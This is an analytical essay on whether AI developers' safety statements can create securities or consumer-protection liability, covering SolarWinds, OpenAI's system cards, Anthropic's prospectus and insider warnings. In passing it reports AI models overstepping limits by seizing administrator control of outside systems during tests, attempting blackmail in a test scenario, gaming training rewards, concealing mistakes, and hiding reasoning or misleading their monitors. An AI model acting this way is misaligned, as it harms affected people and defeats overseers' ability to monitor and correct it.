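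SolarWinds had posted a "Security Statement" on its website that described, among other things, how it controlled passwords and access to its systems. The SEC contrasted this with internal assessments. When it announced the case, it quoted a 2018 presentation that Brown had received, in which a company engineer called the remote access setup "not very secure". The SEC can demand documents before it sues, so it could give the author's role, the date and a recipient, which the Ohio pension fund could not do in its case against Meta.

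In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let the fraud claim based on the Security Statement proceed, according to Winston & Strawn (2025). The law firm Perkins Coie explained that the judge found the allegations about Brown's state of mind sufficient and attributed that state of mind to the company. The judge also allowed a claim that Brown took part in a scheme to defraud by promoting the statement. But he treated SolarWinds' other public statements before the attack as puffery, and held that the company's first reports to investors about the attack were not misleading.

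The SolarWinds claim that survived concerned a specific statement, which the company had written mainly for customers. A system card also describes specific tests and safeguards, and its readers are mostly users, researchers and officials, though investors can read it too. The SolarWinds ruling suggests that a card could support a securities claim if the company was selling shares and the safeguards mattered to buyers.

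No judge or jury decided whether the Security Statement was false. In July 2025 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, subject to approval by the SEC's commissioners. Instead, on 20 November, the SEC agreed to drop the case permanently. It said it made the decision "in the exercise of its discretion" and that this did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case (SEC, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) noted that the filing did not address what had changed since July. The dismissal is therefore weak evidence about the merits, but it shows that even a claim that survives a motion to dismiss depends on the agency's willingness to pursue it.

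### Three insiders' complaints about OpenAI's assurances

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it said the model did not score above "medium" risk in any category its framework then covered. That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish the safety tests in about a week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew the results. A spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

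The two accounts do not directly conflict, because OpenAI stated a result and the employees complained about how quickly the company reached it. A hurried test can give the right answer, so the complaint is a reason to trust the rating less, but not proof that it was false. A later report in The Wall Street Journal came closer to contradicting the company. People familiar with the work said that an analysis after the launch had found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's August 2024 system card nevertheless rated persuasion as medium, which the framework permitted. The analysis has not become public. Its date matters because a finding from June could undermine the August card but could not make the May statement dishonest.

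In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" associated with ChatGPT and would relax some restrictions, including on erotica for adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in The New York Times that people should not take the company's word for this and that it should publish its evidence. His experience gave him reason to ask for that evidence, but he had left in 2024, had not seen it, and did not claim to have internal records that contradicted Altman.

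The day before Adler's essay appeared, OpenAI published an estimate that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, the second figure is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said that an update to its model had cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Adler objected that the company had not shown how the number of troubled users had changed over time.

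Whether the figures support Altman depends on what he meant by "issues". If he meant ChatGPT's bad responses to people in distress, a large fall in them is relevant evidence, though OpenAI measured it itself. But if he meant that people were becoming ill, a single week's prevalence is almost no evidence of whether the problem had shrunk or whether ChatGPT had caused any of it.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as an advocate for the company, WIRED reported that December. Its sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as lost jobs. Jason Kwon responded in an internal message that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. A spokesperson defended the economics team and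 said the company had expanded its work.

This is an allegation about what OpenAI chose not to publish, and no specific suppressed finding has come out. To show that the company said one thing and knew another, someone would need an unpublished result that undercuts a public statement by the company on the same question. SB 53 would not help, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover job losses.

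### Changing a promise instead of breaking it

OpenAI could have avoided much of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex by amending its framework before the launch. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't prohibit changes that weaken the framework.

Anthropic made a much larger revision that same month. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the company had matching safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Gallagher recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

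She also reports an argument from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in to the pressure, but the same argument applies to any strict conditional promise, including OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level. The more a company stands to lose by acknowledging that a model is dangerous, the stronger its motive to publish a reassuring assessment. A weaker promise may therefore make safety reports more honest, though it protects the public less.

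A company that openly revises a promise has not necessarily said anything false. Anthropic's old policy described its commitments at the time, as the new one does now. Employees or officials who relied on the pledge to pause can fairly complain that Anthropic abandoned it. To show deception, they would need evidence that Anthropic's leaders never meant to pause, or kept citing the pledge publicly after deciding to drop it. No document showing either has become public.

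Anthropic complies with California's SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, rather than through the revised policy. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for them. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI likewise published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under the same law. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

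When a company has two documents, the more demanding one is harder to enforce. A breach of the Preparedness Framework today might not be a breach of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, but OpenAI did not raise this distinction in its February replies to Nolan. The ban on deceptive statements is broader because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could still break the law by falsely claiming to have followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, even though abandoning the policy would not be illegal.

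### Disclosures that contradict a company's own assessment

A safety report can be honest when it is released and later prove wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI committed to disclosing some of the later evidence against its reports. It published six examples of its models misbehaving, including fabricating information and concealing mistakes, along with criteria for future disclosures. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures, as models evade oversight*, the criteria include "behaviour that challenges a claim in a published safety assessment".

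If OpenAI applies this consistently, readers will learn of some contradictions without an insider leaking them. But the company wrote that it "aims" to disclose "examples", which does not commit it to disclosing every case, and it decides what counts as a challenge to its own claims. Compliance would be easier to check if OpenAI set a deadline and let someone outside the company see the cases it decided not to publish. Even without these changes, an employee who knew that OpenAI had withheld a serious contradiction could point to the published criteria.

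The Federal Trade Commission may also examine what AI developers have told the public. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios described it as an inquiry into AI safety, which could cover the companies' conduct, their statements about it or both. The Commission does not appear to have said publicly that it is investigating deceptive safety claims. To prove deception, it would have to show that the claims mattered to consumers' choices. That would be hard for a clause about OpenAI's internal use of models, but much easier for an assurance that ChatGPT is safe for people in distress.

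## Insider warnings when the company itself admits the danger

When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it gave some details of the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Commission had sent the company a compulsory request that month for information about consumer protection, privacy and product safety. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its own models had broken into other organisations' computers.

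Haugen's complaints had force because Facebook had made reassuring statements that its research undercut. An employee with an alarming memo has a much weaker case if the company has already told every potential shareholder roughly the same thing.

### Anthropic's share offering

A company offering shares to the public must describe its business and risks in a prospectus, which is part of the registration statement it files with the SEC. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. It made the filing public on 26 October and amended it twice in November. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), it sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November.

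Anthropic appears to be the first company devoted to frontier AI whose safety statements became part of a US prospectus, though the distinction is narrow. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, so anything it wrote in its prospectus about xAI's models already carried the same legal risk. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had listed in January in Hong Kong, where US prospectus rules did not apply. Google and Meta also build frontier models, but both went public long before they started building them.

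Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public. Length is a poor measure of candour, however, because a company can bury an important admission among routine ones.

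### What Section 11 changes

Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact when it takes effect. Investors who sue the company do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or was careless. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot.

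This removes the obstacle that defeated many claims against Meta. Suppose the helmet company writes in its prospectus that all nine models passed the impact test, but the report that two had failed never got past the head of engineering. The chief executive believed the statement, so a fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 would probably fail. The company would still be liable under Section 11, because two models failed the test.

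Section 11 also covers some omissions that Rule 10b-5(b) does not, because it expressly applies when a company leaves out a material fact it was required to state. SEC rules require a prospectus to discuss the main factors that make the investment risky. If Anthropic knew of a serious danger to its business and left it out of the prospectus, an investor would not need to find a reassuring sentence that the omission made misleading.

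Opinions keep the protection described in *Omnicare*. Anthropic wrote that it believed building trustworthy AI was a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it". If the market did not reward trustworthy AI, that alone would not show that Anthropic's statement of its belief was false.

The section also applies only to the registration statement, not to speeches or blog posts. Investors must show that their shares were registered under that statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). That may be hard for people who bought Anthropic shares on the exchange, because they can't easily tell whether their shares came from the registered offering. According to The Tech Portal, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day, and those older shares were probably not part of that offering.

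Damages depend on the offering price. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first day and held shares worth $75 when they sued could recover at most $8 a share, the difference between $75 and the $83 offering price. While the shares trade above $83, there is almost nothing to claim. They first fell below that price in early trading on 24 November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. No investor suit over the prospectus seems to have been reported by then, but the shares had begun trading only five days earlier. Investors generally have up to three years from the offering to sue, and less once they discover an error. Whistleblowers may also have complained to the SEC without the public knowing.

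### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's admissions about control were unusually direct for a company selling shares. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes its warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic wrote that its safeguards were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

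Anthropic was similarly open about the limits of its tests. Wang and Soni (2026), who had seen the confidential draft filing, reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* that it discussed models that recognise when someone is evaluating them. Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An insider who revealed that the company's tests were unreliable for that reason would not contradict the filing.

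The past events are the easiest part to check. Anthropic reported that four of its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight.

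NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a wire story, called these failures "previously undisclosed", but the incidents themselves appear to have been disclosed already. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of them on 30 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* then covered an assessment in which the company described all four. Some details may have been new in October, but a reader who relied on the wire story could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had hidden the incidents until it needed to sell shares.

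The fourth incident also shows why it matters that liability does not require intent. It happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company had the transcript all that time, but apparently nobody there knew what it contained. Anthropic's statement in July that it had found three incidents was true. If it had written in a prospectus that month that there had been only three, the statement would have been false, and an honest mistake would have been no defence for the company.

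Anthropic's statements about its safety commitments are harder to interpret. It disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of its next flagship model for more than a month to protect its models and other intellectual property from theft, and warned that similar pauses could reduce its revenue. But it also told investors that its success depended on staying at the frontier, and that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the filing that Anthropic would unilaterally let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

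Amodei sounded less conditional once the shares were trading. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. This may be consistent with the filing, if he meant that Anthropic would hold back a model it considered unsafe and the filing concerned slower progress across the industry. But if internal plans from before 19 November had already committed the company to match its rivals' releases regardless of test results, his promise would have been false when he made it. Because the promise came after the prospectus, investors would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove his state of mind.

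### How a disclosed risk can still mislead

A frank warning removes most claims that the company hid the danger, but it doesn't reduce the danger. If the helmet company prints "two of our nine models crack at six metres per second" in its prospectus, investors can decide whether to buy its shares, but the helmets are no safer, and the people most at risk may never read the warning. Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second prospectus, because Anthropic had written at length about what could go wrong for shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else.

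Anthropic can still mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, as Facebook did after it discovered that Cambridge Analytica had misused user data. Anthropic clearly knew of this problem, since it wrote that its safeguards "have been" circumvented. It is less clear whether Anthropic was as careful elsewhere.

Press accounts conflict over whether Anthropic's filing describes blackmail by AI models as something that has happened or only as a possibility. Mills reported that Anthropic acknowledged that AI models, including its own, have exhibited behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* read the filing as a description of what future models might do, with no suggestion that Claude behaves this way now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its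 risk factors* had earlier objected that the draft listed such behaviour as a possibility, when Claude 4 had already attempted blackmail in May 2025. All three accounts could be based on the text, because Anthropic repeated many of its warnings in slightly different words.

Even on the least favourable reading, an investor's complaint about the blackmail passage would be weak. Claude 4 attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario that Anthropic had set up as a test, and the company published the result at the time. The investor would struggle to show that one tentative verb changed what the market knew. Facebook had made no such announcement to its investors.

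A passage about measurement may be more vulnerable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company added that its ability to measure how well its models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". If its researchers had already recorded such a decline when the registration statement took effect, investors could argue that Anthropic had presented a known problem as a possible one. The evidence would be evaluation reports from before mid-November that compare how often monitoring caught misbehaviour in successive models.

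Outsiders can do some of this checking without a leak. Securities rules require a company to make its confidential drafts public before it markets the shares, so anyone can see whether "have" in one version became "may" in the next. The SEC also normally publishes its correspondence with the company, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. An investigator could then ask about any passage that was softened, though the change alone would not prove deception, since lawyers revise wording for many reasons.

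thezvi had a different complaint, that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence in question begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". An investor who read only that would not learn whether the chief executive shares the concern. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan. His estimate is so well known that the omission probably misled few investors, but it does make the filing less candid than its length suggests.

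### OpenAI without a prospectus

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would stay private for now. It therefore has no registration statement that Section 11 could apply to, and no duty to list its worst risks in one public document. Any investors it misled would have to sue under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

An Anthropic employee who finds a dangerous flaw can therefore look for the relevant sentence in a dated filing that binds the company. An OpenAI employee who finds one has to search system cards, blog posts and executives' remarks, where the wording may be looser and the legal consequences less certain. California's SB 53 narrows this difference for statements about catastrophic risk, because it covers private developers too.

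### What insiders said in the autumn of 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, which suggests he was sincere. But his warning was a forecast, and Anthropic's executives had made similar ones. Wang and Soni reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. On 12 September Hubinger wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was agreeing with Amodei, who had called for a slower pace that day, so he was not accusing the company of concealment.

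David Robinson's essay that autumn was about culture. Criticism of a company's culture is hard to check against records unless the company has made a specific claim about how it works. For example, if the company has said that any safety researcher can delay a launch, the minutes of launch meetings could show whether anyone who tried was overruled.

Axios published the broadest account on 24 November, based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, employees disagreed over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop.

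The sources described two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. A more capable model may find ways to earn the reward without doing what its developers wanted, including by getting past safety rules. The second involves the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which researchers read to catch misbehaviour. The sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

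Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. As summarised in the press, neither reply disputed the descriptions of the models.

None of the statements in these summaries clearly alleges that either company said one thing while knowing another. Several could become part of such an allegation if someone matched them with a specific public statement.

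| What insiders said | Kind of statement | Public statement to compare | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could kill all humans (Coxon) | Risk warning | Anthropic's warning of existential risk, which agrees with it | None yet, because it concerns the future |
| Unreleased models were difficult or at times impossible to control in tests | Report of present facts | Anthropic's warnings about control; OpenAI's system cards | Test logs and containment reports, with dates |
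| Some models write misleading explanations for their monitors | Report of present facts | Anthropic's sentence that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" | Monitoring results for successive models |
| Leaders may put profit above safety | Prediction about conduct | Amodei's promise not to bend to business pressure | Advice given before each release, and the decision |

The reports about control come closest to a contradiction. Anthropic had written that it found no evidence of its models trying to evade oversight, while Axios' sources described models that deceived their monitors. But Anthropic was writing about four incidents, and the sources were describing tests of unreleased models. It is also not clear from the summaries which company each source worked for. To prove a contradiction, an insider would have to show that such deception occurred in those four incidents, or that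 Anthropic had made a broader denial elsewhere.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a hostile summary of the Axios report, adds that several employees thought their executives had "grown out of touch with how severe the risks are". This criticism would help executives defend themselves against a charge of fraud, because people who are out of touch may not know that what they say is wrong. It would not help Anthropic under Section 11 if a factual statement in the prospectus were false. Briefings that staff sent to executives, and any sign that the executives read them, would help show what the executives knew.

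Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, has already asked Anthropic for some of the relevant records. He wrote to Amodei in August about the incidents the company had disclosed in July, and in a follow-up letter he called its reply "insufficient" (Casar, 2026). Anthropic had not released the logs or said how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment it was supposed to run in. That number would be a better test of the company's account than any employee's general impression. A refusal to give it is not evidence that the number is high, since logs can also reveal security weaknesses and customers' data.

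### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over information they had shared. The information is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was evidence of a false statement, a warning about a model, or a trade secret.

An employee who gives a rival the details of a training method can usually expect to lose the job, even if the motive was to make AI safer. But the law may protect one who gives a regulator evidence that a safety report was false, depending on the regulator and the employee's role. Judging the dismissals would require knowing what the researchers passed on, who received it, and what OpenAI knew about their reasons. Their work on safety doesn't answer these questions, but it makes it more important for someone independent of the company to see the material.

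### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Many people think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products for commercial or political reasons. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release also implies that it is extremely capable, which may appeal to investors. Tom's Hardware reported that President Trump had called the recent warnings "a hoax" and that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the developers' fears a "distraction". Chinese state media described Anthropic's call for a slowdown as a response to Chinese competition.

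Prospectus warnings are weak evidence of what executives believe, because they also protect the company from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Actions that cost money are better evidence. Anthropic's month-long delay in training is one example, but its stated purpose was to prevent theft, which any company with valuable software would want to do.

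The commercial explanation fits the employees less well than it fits their employers. Many of Axios' sources probably hold shares or options that would lose value if investors took their warnings seriously. Anthropic's shares fell below the offering price on the day the Axios report appeared, but major news from Nvidia had come out the day before, so the report may not have been the cause.

If the sceptics are right, the companies may have misled investors about what their products can do. A developer that publicly warns of dangerous abilities while its own tests show a mediocre model has also said one thing and known another. The same evaluation reports would show whether a developer had done this. The insiders quoted by Axios allege instead that the unreleased models are far more capable than anything the companies have sold.

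### A lawsuit built on public warnings

On 12 November, a week before Anthropic's shares began trading, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs include the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* seeks a court order rather than compensation. That law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property.

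The plaintiffs quote the executives' warnings and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems but are making them more powerful anyway. They do not claim that the companies hid the danger. The states suing Meta needed emails to Zuckerberg and a pretrial deposition to show what executives knew, while these plaintiffs could use interviews, blog posts and the amended prospectus that Anthropic had filed two days earlier.

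Some of the quotations are poor evidence of what a company knew. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but he was speaking loosely about a technology OpenAI had yet to build. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, nearly a decade before he founded xAI. Amodei's estimate that there is a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" shows that he believes the risk is serious, but not that he knows any particular model will injure someone.

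The companies' accounts of actual incidents are better evidence, because they concern identified models and events that the companies confirmed. After July, OpenAI could not plausibly claim to be unaware that its agents might break out of a test. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been" circumvented acknowledges that the problem has already occurred, which helps the plaintiffs but also protects the company against investors.

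Even if the plaintiffs prove knowledge this way, they still have to prove the hardest parts of their case: that developing these systems is unlawful or unfair, that they have suffered a loss, and that a judge could write a workable order against five of the largest AI developers. Their approach does not require a leaked document, but it brings many of the difficulties of both a harm claim and a risk warning.

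The suit could also discourage chief executives from giving honest estimates of the risk of catastrophe, if lawyers can quote those estimates as admissions. Anthropic now has to describe its material risks to shareholders in its SEC filings, but OpenAI has more freedom to stay silent about its risks while it remains private.
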